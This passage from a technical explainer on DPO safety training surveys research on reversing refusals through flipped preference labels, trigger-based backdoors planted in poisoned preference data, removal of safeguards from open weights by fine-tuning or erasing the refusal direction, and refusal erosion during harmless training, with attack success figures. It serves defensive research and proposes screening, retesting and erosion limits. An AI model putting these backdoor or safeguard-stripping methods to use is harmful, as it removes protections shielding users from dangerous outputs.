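A new run normally uses the model it starts from as the reference, so every margin starts at zero again. In the first worked example, safety training cut the loss from 0.69 to 0.44. If a new run reverses the preference in that pair, its loss starts at 0.69, and undoing the safety training by moving both responses back to their original log-probabilities lowers it by the same amount, to 0.44.

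Using the pre-safety-training model as the reference wouldn't help. The reversed pair would then start at a margin of −0.6, with a weight of 0.65 instead of 0.5, so DPO would push against the refusal even harder.

Reversed training has to close the gap in log-probability that safety training leaves between the refusal and the harmful answer. In the example, the refusal starts at −8 and the harmful answer at −24, a gap of 16. With $\beta=0.1$, reversed training closes that gap when the margin reaches 1.6, and the pair still has a weight of 0.17 at that point. Reversed training also may not need to teach the model much, because DPO leaves most of the components that produce harmful text in place.

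### When only some labels are wrong

Suppose a dataset contains many copies of one pair, and a share $\varepsilon$ of them is reversed. The average loss is

$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m)-\varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)$$

It is lowest where $\sigma(m)=1-\varepsilon$, which gives a best margin of

$$m^*=\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

With 10% of the copies reversed, the best margin is about 2.2. It falls to 0.85 at 30% and to zero at 50%, where the two kinds of copy cancel out. Above 50% it is negative, and the model learns to favor the harmful answer. At $\beta=0.1$ and a margin of 2.2, the refusal can still gain 22 units of log-probability relative to the harmful answer, so random errors in 10% of the copies limit the training but don't reverse it.

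A loss can also correct for random errors. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, analyze two ways to do this. Conservative DPO applies the mixed loss above to every pair, so even a correctly labeled pair has a finite best margin. Their own robust DPO, one of the losses in the Falcon comparison, subtracts the second part instead:

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(m)-\varepsilon\,L(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

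Here $L(m)=-\log\sigma(m)$ is the ordinary loss. At an error rate of 10%, a correctly labeled pair contributes $1.125\,L(m)-0.125\,L(-m)$, and a reversed one contributes $1.125\,L(-m)-0.125\,L(m)$. Averaging the two with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 gives $L(m)$, the loss on correct labels.

The method makes the estimate noisier. The bound on the trained model's error grows by a factor of $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which is 1.25 when 10% of pairs are reversed and 5 when 40% are. The method also assumes that the reversals are random and that the trainer knows their rate, which must be below half. Someone sabotaging the data, however, would choose which pairs to reverse. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) addresses this harder case, in which the defender knows only an upper limit on the number of reversed pairs and has no clean data to check against.

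### Poisoned preference data

The formula describes copies of one pair, where nothing but the label distinguishes reversed copies from correct ones. If all the reversed pairs share a recognizable mark, such as a secret word in the prompt, the model can fit both kinds of label by refusing ordinary prompts and complying with marked ones. Every marked pair is reversed, so the effective error rate among them is 100%, however small their share of the dataset. Researchers call the mark a trigger and the resulting behavior a backdoor.

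*Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) measured how many reversed pairs it takes to make 7-billion-parameter models harmful through DPO, using a public dataset of 42,537 safety pairs. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) had earlier reported a similar test on RLHF with data from the same source. The table gives the approximate share of poisoned pairs at which each attack worked.

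| Training | Trigger in the prompt | Choice of pairs | Share of bad pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | No | Random | 50% |
| DPO | No | Selected for influence | 25% |
| DPO | Yes | Random | 4–5% |
| DPO | Yes | Selected for influence | 0.5% |
| RLHF, reward model only | Yes | Random | 0.5% |
| RLHF, final chat model | Yes | Random | 5% |

Without a trigger, the attack needs so many bad pairs that Pathmanathan and colleagues call it impractical. The figure for random pairs is consistent with the formula, in which the best margin reaches zero at 50%.

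The figure of 0.5%, or about 212 pairs, deserves more caution, since it comes from Llama 2 after several passes through the data. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the responses from 1 to 5. After five passes, the average was 3.42 with 0.5% selected pairs, about the same as with 4% random pairs. After two passes, it was 2.09, compared with 1.99 for 0.5% random pairs. On Mistral, 0.5% had a much weaker effect than 1%. Selecting the pairs also required a model already trained on the clean data, and the most influential pairs for Llama 2 hardly overlapped with those for the other two models, so a dishonest annotator without access to the developer's model would probably have to rely on random pairs.

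In RLHF, the bad labels affect the reward model first and the chat model afterwards. With 0.5% of the data poisoned, the reward model's accuracy at preferring the safer response fell from 75% to 44% when the trigger was present. But the chat model became harmful only when about 5% of the data was poisoned, perhaps because an attacker can't label the responses that the model writes during reinforcement learning. So DPO and RLHF are about equally vulnerable when the poisoned pairs are random. DPO looks more vulnerable when an attacker can select the pairs, which made little difference to the RLHF reward model. Part of this difference may come from training length, since the main RLHF runs made one pass over the data and the DPO runs made up to five. With two passes, poisoning 3% of the data was enough to make the RLHF chat model harmful as well.

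Ordinary testing won't reveal a backdoor. Rando and Tramèr's reward models were as accurate as before on prompts without the trigger, even with 10% of the data poisoned. Filtering the data is also unreliable. When Pathmanathan and colleagues removed the 10% of pairs with the highest loss, they missed most of the poisoned ones. Removing the 10% with the lowest loss caught about 60% of the poisoned pairs when those had been deliberately selected, but did poorly when they had been chosen at random.

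Controlling who writes the prompts is more promising, because a backdoor needs both a marked prompt and a wrong label. If one person writes the prompt and someone else ranks the responses, a single dishonest annotator can't supply both. Rando and Tramèr mention this arrangement but don't test it.

The choice of $\beta$ also matters. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that models trained with a lower $\beta$ were easier to poison, because they could move further from the reference model. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) reports that a smaller $\beta$ makes DPO more stable on unreliable data, but this result concerns noise in individual data points, so it isn't a good reason for a developer worried about sabotage to lower $\beta$. The same paper finds DPO weak against reversed pairs and proposes a loss that adjusts how much each pair counts.

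### Models behind an interface

Some companies let customers fine-tune a model without giving them its weights. Customers can submit reversed pairs, but the company still runs the training. It can inspect the data, mix in correctly labeled safety pairs, change the loss and test the result before anyone uses it. It can also run a guard model alongside the customized model to screen prompts and responses.

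Control over the training loss seems to be especially valuable to a defender. *Defending against Reverse Preference Attacks is Difficult* (Rosati et al., 2024) studied reinforcement learning with a reward that favors harmful answers. Defenses that kept refusals likely during this training protected the models well when the defender controlled the loss. Defenses that had to be built into the weights before the attack were less effective.

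Offering a model only through an interface does not guarantee its safety. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites a study in which Zhan et al. used a closed model's fine-tuning service to remove its RLHF protections. A company that offers such a service should therefore rerun its safety tests on every customized model. Those tests would also catch cases where fine-tuning on harmless customer data weakened the model's refusals.

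Once the weights are public, the developer loses all of these controls. The same paper cites work by Lermen et al. that undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model for under $200 of computing. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) points out that guard models can't stop anyone from changing the weights. The developer also can't recall downloaded copies, so any lasting protection has to be in the weights at release.

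### Safeguards for released weights

Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to make safety training harder to remove. The International AI Safety Report 2026, cited in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), calls this work promising but so far hard to make robust. According to a review cited in *TamperBench*, developers often report that their safeguards resist thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning, while outside testers have found that the best ones hold for only several hundred.

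In that study, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open models against nine kinds of tampering, and searched over 40 configurations for each combination of model and attack. They counted only attacks that kept at least 90% of the model's score on a knowledge test, since a broken model is little use to an attacker. Every model, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with built-in safeguards, reached a StrongREJECT score above 0.74 under its worst attack.

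Eight of the nine attacks are forms of supervised fine-tuning and the other alters the model's internal representations, so none uses DPO on reversed pairs. A safeguard could in principle resist reversed pairs better than it resists these attacks, but an attacker with the weights would use whichever method works.

*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tests two safeguards against harmful fine-tuning under two attacks that involve no fine-tuning, prefilling and erasing the refusal direction. TAR (tampering attack resistance) simulates harmful fine-tuning during safety training and uses a DPO loss to make the altered model still prefer refusals. SEAM arranges the weights so that harmful fine-tuning damages the model's general ability. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on BeaverTails for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, along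 with MMLU accuracy before any attack.

| Safeguard | ASR, no attack (%) | ASR, prefilling (%) | ASR, refusal direction erased (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 20 | 85 | 68.0 |
| SEAM | 2 | 6 | 73 | 63.0 |
| TAR | 5 | 9 | 26 | 47.4 |

SEAM gave little protection once the refusal direction was erased. TAR gave more, but it lowered the model's MMLU score by 20 points, so some of its apparent safety may come from damage to the model. The figures for the erased direction favor the attacker because they count a request as answered if any of 96 versions of the edit worked. With a single version chosen on separate prompts, the ASR was 58% for SEAM and 6% for TAR.

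TAR's advantage is uncertain, however. In another comparison with the same model and benchmark, its ASR with the refusal direction erased was 83%. Harmful fine-tuning, the attack the safeguards were designed for, raised the ASR to 76.6% with no safeguard, 73.4% with SEAM and 50.4% with TAR. Adding a defense that simulates the erased direction during training lowered TAR's ASR to 43% under fine-tuning and 67% under erasure. This was the best combination in the study.

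*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) challenges the idea that removing dangerous knowledge before release is safer than protecting refusals. It re-examines models that had seemed slow to relearn harmful material after their developers filtered the pretraining data. The paper reproduces that slowness in an unfiltered model with little effort by changing its parameterization, which is how the weights encode what the model computes.

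This can happen even with a single weight. Suppose one model uses a weight $w$ directly, while another stores a number $u$ and uses $0.1u$ as the weight. The two models give identical outputs when $w = 0.1u$, but a step of plain gradient descent at the same learning rate moves the second model's effective weight only a hundredth as far. An evaluator who counts training steps would call the second model more resistant, although both models contain the same knowledge.

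### Spreading refusals across more of the network

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, try to make refusals depend on more of the model. Earlier studies had found that disabling a small share of neurons can remove most refusals while leaving general ability largely intact. Their method switches off these safety neurons during DPO, a few at a time and starting with the most important, so that the rest of the network has to learn to refuse without them. It then switches all of them back on, so the finished model has both the old and the new ways of refusing.

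The table shows results before and after this training. The middle two columns give StrongREJECT scores, and the last column gives the average success rate of ten prompt attacks, each a different kind of rewording.

| Model | Safety neurons disabled | Refusal direction erased | Prompt attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.80 → 0.08 | 41.6 → 13.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.81 → 0.11 | 0.75 → 0.05 | 48.3 → 17.8 |
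| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 → 0.33 | 0.57 → 0.30 | 53.1 → 33.0 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.79 → 0.13 | 0.70 → 0.09 | 68.8 → 27.2 |

The attack on safety neurons searched for them again in the hardened models, so the improvement doesn't come from hiding the original ones. Tripling the length of that search raised the scores only to between 0.25 and 0.39. Gradually switching off neurons accounts for most of the improvement. On Gemma, DPO on the same data with no neurons switched off lowered the first score from 0.71 to 0.52, while the full method lowered it to 0.23.

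The side effects seem small. MMLU fell by at most about three points, and over-refusal on XSTest stayed at or below 4%. The over-refusal figure is probably too low, because the training data included 150 of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts and the test used the other 100.

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko exclude adversarial fine-tuning from their threat model, so their results don't show whether the hardened models withstand training on reversed pairs. They may not, because a DPO run can change all the routes to refusal together, whereas switching off neurons or erasing a direction leaves the other routes intact. A direct test would give the hardened model and a plain DPO model the same amount of reversed training and compare their ASR and general ability at several points. Until a safeguard passes such tests by outside evaluators, a developer deciding whether to release weights should judge the model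 by what it can do with its refusals removed.

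## Preserving safety during further training on ordinary data

Further training can also remove a model's refusals unintentionally, which is called refusal erosion. For example, after a developer trains a safe model to write better summaries, or a customer tunes it on support tickets, the model may answer harmful requests that it used to refuse.

The first evidence came from SFT. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues found that training on harmless, widely used datasets weakened the safety of chat models, though less than training on harmful examples did. In *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024), Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju then tested how training on general-purpose human preferences affected toxicity, stereotypical bias, machine ethics, truthfulness and privacy. The training didn't reliably improve results on these tests and often made them worse.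 The tests didn't measure refusal, but the results undercut the assumption that a model people prefer is also safer.

### How ordinary preferences teach a model to refuse less

General preference datasets record which of two answers people liked better, and people seldom like a refusal. *Let Them Down Easy!*, a 2025 study of how users react to chatbots' safety limits, found that users reacted most negatively to direct refusals and least negatively to partial compliance. The way the chatbot responded explained about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate participants found a response, while the user's intent explained 0.04%. The study measured reactions, not training labels, but a rater who reacts the same way will often mark the refusal as the worse response, perhaps even when the request is harmful.

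The refusal then becomes the rejected response, and DPO makes it less likely. The result is a contrast pair if the prompt was harmless, or a reversed pair if the prompt was harmful, even though the rater labeled it honestly. Either kind of pair can make the model less likely to refuse other harmful requests, because a model often refuses harmful and harmless requests in the same words and, as Arditi and colleagues found, through the same direction in its activations.

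A small example shows which refusals are lost first. Suppose training lowers the log-odds of refusing (the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of refusing to the probability of not refusing) by 2 on every prompt.

| Request | Refusal rate before (%) | Refusal rate after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless but looks dangerous | 20 | 3 |
| Harmful but mildly worded | 80 | 35 |
| Blatantly harmful | 99.9 | 99.3 |

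Over-refusal nearly disappears, and the model refuses blatantly harmful requests about as often as before. But it refuses mildly worded harmful requests less than half as often.

Some evidence suggests that harmless training does cause a general shift of this kind. *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared the activations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct before and after SFT on harmless instructions. The fine-tuned model still separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, but its position had changed along a "compliance direction", the average difference between activations for harmful answers and for refusals. The model seemed to detect harm about as well as before but answer anyway.

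In the most extreme case, *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (Yoon, Jeung and colleagues, 2026) reports that tuning Llama-3.1-8B to reduce over-refusal cut its over-refusal rate from 8.8% to 0.4% but raised the attack success rate from 11.3% to 87.3%.

### Whether late pretraining protects refusals

Two models that refuse equally often after SFT can differ in how much their refusal rates fall during the next training stage. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) traced such a difference to the text used at the end of pretraining.

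The experiment started from a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model about 49 billion tokens into pretraining. Six copies of the model were each trained on 500 million more tokens from a single source. One copy got ordinary web text. Another got safety text, made up of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers, and critiques or revisions of those drafts. The other four got differently filtered web text, writing about norms and AI behavior, mathematical text, and synthetic educational text.

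Every branch then went through the same SFT on 100,000 instruction examples, some of which taught refusal, and the same DPO on 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. In a separate test, the researchers replaced UltraFeedback with about 20,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two models' answers. They measured erosion as the refusal rate on harmful prompts after SFT minus the rate after DPO.

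The table gives erosion in percentage points for the two main branches.

| Harmful prompts | UltraFeedback, web text | UltraFeedback, safety text | Chatbot Arena, web text | Chatbot Arena, safety text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 | 10.2 | 7.7 |
| XSTest, harmful half | 51.9 | 35.7 | 15.5 | 11.7 |
| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 | 9.1 | 6.8 |

After SFT, the web branch refused 89.5% of the prompts on average and the safety branch 88.2%, so the safety branch did not start with a higher refusal rate. With either preference dataset, the safety text prevented about a quarter of the drop in refusals. The size of the drop is more worrying, because DPO on UltraFeedback, a common choice for making a model more helpful, took the web branch from refusing nine in ten harmful requests to fewer than six in ten. The training also brought little measurable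 benefit, since both models still ranked the chosen response first in only about half of the held-out UltraFeedback pairs.

The web branch lost fewer points with Chatbot Arena preferences than with UltraFeedback, but the shorter training could account for most of the difference. The Chatbot Arena run had about 160 training steps and the UltraFeedback run had 469, and the losses per step were similar, at 0.06 and 0.07 points.

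Each figure averages three random seeds, with standard deviations of 1.5 points or less. The seeds cover SFT, DPO and evaluation, but each branch seems to have had only one run of late pretraining, so an accident in that run would affect all three seeds. In a repeat on Pythia-1B, erosion was 25.3 points after web text and 10.5 after safety text, which makes it less likely that an accident explains the difference.

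#### What the safety text preserved

The safety branch also kept more of its unnecessary refusals. The researchers checked their phrase-based refusal counts with WildGuard, a trained classifier. By WildGuard's count, DPO lowered the refusal rate by 9.8 points less in the safety branch than in the web branch on OR-Bench's toxic prompts, and by 12.8 points less on its hard harmless prompts. WildGuard's ratings also showed at most a weak difference in how harmful the two models' outputs were. So in OLMo the safety text seems to have preserved a general tendency to refuse, whether or not refusal was justified. The two Pythia branches had almost identical over-refusal after DPO, at 37.8% and 37.7%, so the extra over-refusal may not be inevitable.

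The protection doesn't come from refusal phrases, because the writing about norms contained more of them than the safety text did but gave no consistent protection. The result for the synthetic educational text is harder to explain, since that branch's refusal rate after DPO was statistically indistinguishable from the safety branch's.

Two further branches were trained on the same safety text and web text, in opposite orders. Average erosion was 21 points when the safety text came last and 36 when it came first.

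#### Erosion without any preference pairs

Lu and colleagues also trained the two main branches with GRPO to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, using no preference pairs and a reward that depended on the arithmetic. Both branches learned the task equally well, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web branch and 6.1 in the safety branch. Marking refusals as the worse response is therefore only one cause of erosion. Training that never rewards a refusal can also weaken refusals as a side effect, so a developer who removed every rejected refusal from a preference dataset would still have to check for erosion.

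These experiments probably overstate how much a finished model would lose. When the researchers repeated the test on a checkpoint that had seen about 4 trillion tokens, the web branch still refused 85% of harmful prompts on average after DPO, so it lost at most 15 points. The benefit of the safety text also shrank, from 9.1 points on the unfiltered test prompts to about 0.5, because 500 million tokens were now a tiny share of pretraining. Developers of large models would presumably need far more safety text to get the same protection.

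### Safety after each stage of an open pipeline

*What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (2026) compared checkpoints of OLMo-3.1-32B released after successive stages of SFT, DPO, and reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards. It tested whether examples of compliance with harmless requests would make the model more likely to answer a harmful one. The test prompts contained 32 examples of compliance with harmful requests and a varying number of examples of compliance with harmless ones.

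After SFT, the model complied with the harmful request more often when the prompt contained more harmless compliance. This effect was no longer statistically significant after DPO, and it didn't return after reinforcement learning. In this pipeline, DPO coincided with a clearer separation between being helpful and answering harmful requests, the opposite of what happened with the small OLMo-2 models.

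The two results measure different things. The OLMo-3.1 comparison measures how much harmless examples change the model's behavior, not how often it refuses overall. A model could comply often at every stage even if harmless examples had no effect on it. The preference data also differed, since the small models were trained on UltraFeedback, which rewards helpfulness.

Neuwinger and colleagues' results suggest that the data matter more than the order of the stages. Their DPO pairs favored both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and the attack success rate on Olmo-3-7B fell after SFT and again after DPO. A DPO stage after SFT can therefore strengthen or erode refusals, and the final model's score alone doesn't show which stage caused the change.

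### DPO and activation steering after harmless fine-tuning

Safety behavior trained with DPO can erode during further training, and another kind of safeguard might last longer. *When Do Model Internals Help?* compared DPO with three steering methods, which change the model's activations during generation without changing its weights.

Contrastive activation addition (CAA) adds the average difference between activations for safe and unsafe responses. Probe steering trains a linear classifier to separate the two kinds of response and adds the direction it finds. Flow steering trains a small network to move unsafe activations towards safe ones. All four methods used the same 5,406 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, each with one safe and one unsafe response. The models were Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, all instruction-tuned.

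The researchers then fine-tuned every model on 20,000 harmless examples from Alpaca-Cleaned. They didn't repeat the DPO afterwards or recompute the steering. The table shows average results across the three models before and after this fine-tuning. AIM is a role-play jailbreak, and refusal suppression discourages the model from refusing in its normal ways. The over-refusal results are from XSTest.

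| Safeguard | AIM, ASR before → after (%) | Refusal suppression, ASR before → after (%) | Over-refusal before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1 → 73.5 | 28.8 → 39.4 | 20.5 → 16.9 |
| DPO | 2.7 → 43.6 | 1.7 → 14.9 | 27.7 → 17.5 |
| CAA | 40.7 → 73.9 | 29.1 → 39.8 | 21.7 → 16.4 |
| Probe steering | 40.9 → 73.5 | 28.9 → 39.1 | 20.3 → 16.4 |
| Flow steering | 30.8 → 60.2 | 19.8 → 35.8 | 28.1 → 30.8 |

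DPO lost the most protection during fine-tuning, with its attack success rate (ASR) rising by an average of 27 points over the two jailbreaks. But it had more protection to begin with, and ASR rose by 21.5 points even in the models with no added safeguard. After fine-tuning, the DPO version still had the lowest ASR of the five versions on every model and under both jailbreaks. CAA and probe steering had added almost no protection, so fine-tuning could remove little.

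Flow steering was the only real alternative to DPO, but it lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's MMLU accuracy from 57.6% to 43.2%, whereas accuracy after DPO was 58.2%. How well its protection survived fine-tuning also depended on the layer where it was applied, and a low ASR before fine-tuning did not predict a low one afterwards. On Llama under AIM, steering at layer 16 gave an ASR of 15.3% before fine-tuning and 9.9% after, while steering at layer 8 gave 7.7% before and 71.2% after.

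#### The same fine-tuning on different models

The averages conceal very different outcomes. The next table shows the DPO models one at a time.

| Model trained with DPO | Plain harmful requests, ASR before → after (%) | AIM, ASR before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.0 → 8.0 | 1.3 → 41.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.0 → 1.9 | 0.0 → 2.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.3 → 1.0 | 6.7 → 86.9 |

Llama kept nearly all its protection. Qwen2.5-14B looked just as safe on plain requests, but the AIM jailbreak now worked on it almost nine times out of ten. AIM's success rate on the 14B model without DPO rose from 23.3% to 96.2%, so most of this loss of protection probably comes from how the underlying model responds to the fine-tuning data. Both jailbreaks were fixed prompts, and some results come from a single training run, so small differences between models could be chance.

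#### The effect of pair quality

On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the researchers also varied the number of DPO pairs and whether they filtered them. The filter kept only pairs with an explicitly safe response and an explicitly unsafe one. The table gives ASR under refusal suppression, before any harmless fine-tuning. The original model's ASR was 34.9%.

| Number of pairs | Unfiltered (%) | Filtered (%) |
|---|---|---|
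| 100 | 34.6 | 33.9 |
| 500 | 33.3 | 28.8 |
| 1,000 | 31.4 | 24.0 |
| 2,000 | 26.3 | 12.8 |
| 5,000 unfiltered or 5,406 filtered | 25.0 | 0.3 |
| 40,000 | 12.2 | – |
| 63,094 | 9.9 | – |

About 2,000 filtered pairs did as well as 40,000 unfiltered ones. Larger sets also meant more training steps, which should have favored the unfiltered data, so the advantage of clear contrast is probably real. Flow steering did slightly better than DPO with 100 to 500 filtered pairs, but DPO did better with 1,000.

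The 0.3% is less impressive because the DPO model trained on those 5,406 pairs also refused 69.2% of harmless XSTest prompts, up from 47.6%. The evidence from Llama is cleaner. DPO on the filtered pairs reduced its attack success rate to zero under both jailbreaks, with over-refusal of 8.8%. Training on all 63,094 unfiltered pairs left attack success rates of 2.9% and 12.5%, with over-refusal of 9.2%.

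The researchers reported the effect of harmless fine-tuning only for models trained on filtered pairs, so the experiment doesn't show that better pairs make safety last longer. Fine-tuning the models trained on unfiltered pairs on the same Alpaca examples would be an easy way to test this.

### Keeping refusals through later training

A developer who has to keep training a safe model can combine four measures. The evidence for them is uneven, and no experiment has tested all four together.

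#### Mix in safety pairs

If the new preference data contain no harmful prompts, nothing in the loss rewards refusing them. Adding safety pairs supplies that reward. Li and colleagues mixed safety pairs into Bilibili's DPO data but report no version trained without them, so their results don't show whether the pairs helped preserve safety.

Neuwinger and colleagues provide better evidence, although they also lacked such a control. Fewer than one in ten of their DPO pairs for Apertus rewarded refusing a harmful request, but those pairs, together with the extra SFT term in the loss, may have been enough to keep safety from eroding.

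The right share of safety pairs depends on the model and the new data. A developer can start near one pair in ten, measure both refusal rates, and adjust. The mix should also include contrast pairs.

#### Screen the new data

A content filter screens for harmful text, and ordinary data contain little of it. Zhang and colleagues found that selecting data with such a filter can preserve safety less well than selecting at random. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on the 1,000 examples from Dolly, a harmless instruction dataset, that Llama Guard 3 rated least risky. The attack success rate on DirectHarm4, a set of plain harmful requests, rose to 66.8%, compared with 37.0% after training on 1,000 random examples.

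Their own method scores each example by how far it would move the model towards compliance:

$$\text{score}=\big(h(y')-h(y)\big)\cdot v$$

Here $v$ is the compliance direction, $h(y')$ is the average activation over the dataset's response to a prompt, and $h(y)$ is the average over the model's own response to the same prompt. To save computation, the method replaces $h(y)$ with the activation at the end of the prompt. Training on the 1,000 Dolly examples with the lowest scores resulted in an ASR of 2.0%, below the original model's 12.8%.

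For a more realistic test, Zhang and colleagues took 10,000 examples and removed the 20% with the highest scores. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on DirectHarm4.

| Model and data | Before fine-tuning (%) | After, unfiltered data (%) | After, riskiest 20% removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, Alpaca | 12.8 | 23.8 | 14.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Alpaca | 11.0 | 61.8 | 32.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Alpaca | 9.5 | 61.8 | 26.8 |
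| Llama-3.1-8B, Dolly | 11.0 | 80.5 | 47.0 |

Screening cut the damage substantially, but in three of the four cases ASR still ended at well over twice its original level. The riskiest examples also tended to be open-ended questions with long answers, so removing them could remove much of what the developer wants the model to learn. The table omits the Dolly results for the other two models because the paper reports some identical rows for both, which suggests a copying error.

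These experiments used SFT. The natural equivalent for preference data would be to compare each pair's chosen and rejected responses along the compliance direction, but this is untested. A simpler check is to look at the prompt of every pair whose rejected response is a refusal. If the prompt is harmful, the developer should swap the responses or drop the pair. If it is harmless, the pair can stay, provided there are enough safety pairs to balance it.

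#### Retest after every stage

A retest needs jailbreaks as well as plain requests, as the results for Qwen2.5-14B show. The arithmetic experiment shows that the retest should follow every training stage, including those unrelated to safety or preferences. It is also needed when two models score the same after SFT, though developers often skip it then. Lu and colleagues' branches were within about a point of each other after SFT but seven points apart after DPO.

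The retest should use the same prompts, judge and sampling settings each time. It should also include harmless prompts, because without them a developer can't distinguish a loss of justified refusals from a fall in over-refusal. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, the harmless fine-tuning raised ASR under AIM by 40 points and cut over-refusal from 69.2% to 32.4%. Testing several checkpoints within a stage also helps, because erosion builds up during training and an earlier checkpoint may already have most of the benefit of fine-tuning.

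#### Set a limit before training

There is no agreed limit on how much erosion of safety behavior is acceptable, so the developer has to choose one. It is preferable to do this before seeing the results, because an attractive new model could tempt the developer to accept more erosion.

The limit has to be larger than the noise in the test. Suppose a model refuses 475 of 500 harmful prompts. After the next stage, it answers 15 that it used to refuse and refuses 5 that it used to answer, a net loss of 10 refusals, or 2 percentage points. With 20 changed answers, chance alone would typically move the total by about $\sqrt{20}\approx4.5$ prompts, or 0.9 points. The 2-point loss is therefore probably real, but a limit of half a point would stop many runs because of noise.

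The model's safety scores after each stage of further training should be compared with its scores just after safety training. If each stage is instead allowed to lose 3 points relative to the one before, four stages that lose 2 points each will all pass, even though the model has lost 8 points in total. Each jailbreak also needs its own limit, because an average over several could hide a complete failure on one.

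When a run crosses the limit, the developer can return to the last acceptable checkpoint and continue with more safety pairs or a lower learning rate. Lu and colleagues found that lowering DPO's learning rate from $5\times10^{-7}$ to $2\times10^{-7}$ reduced erosion in both branches. Another round of safety DPO at the end can be as cheap as the Egida runs, but it needs a separate over-refusal test.

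A service that controls generation can also add a monitor. *When Do Model Internals Help?* applied a linear classifier to the activations produced by each response and replaced flagged responses with a refusal. For the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B, this cut average ASR over the two jailbreaks from 50.0% to 4.2%, slightly below its level before the fine-tuning, while over-refusal rose only from 10.8% to 12.4%. The classifier itself takes almost no compute, but in this test it used the activations of a separate 32-billion-parameter model, which had to process every response again. The jailbreaks were also not designed to evade the classifier.
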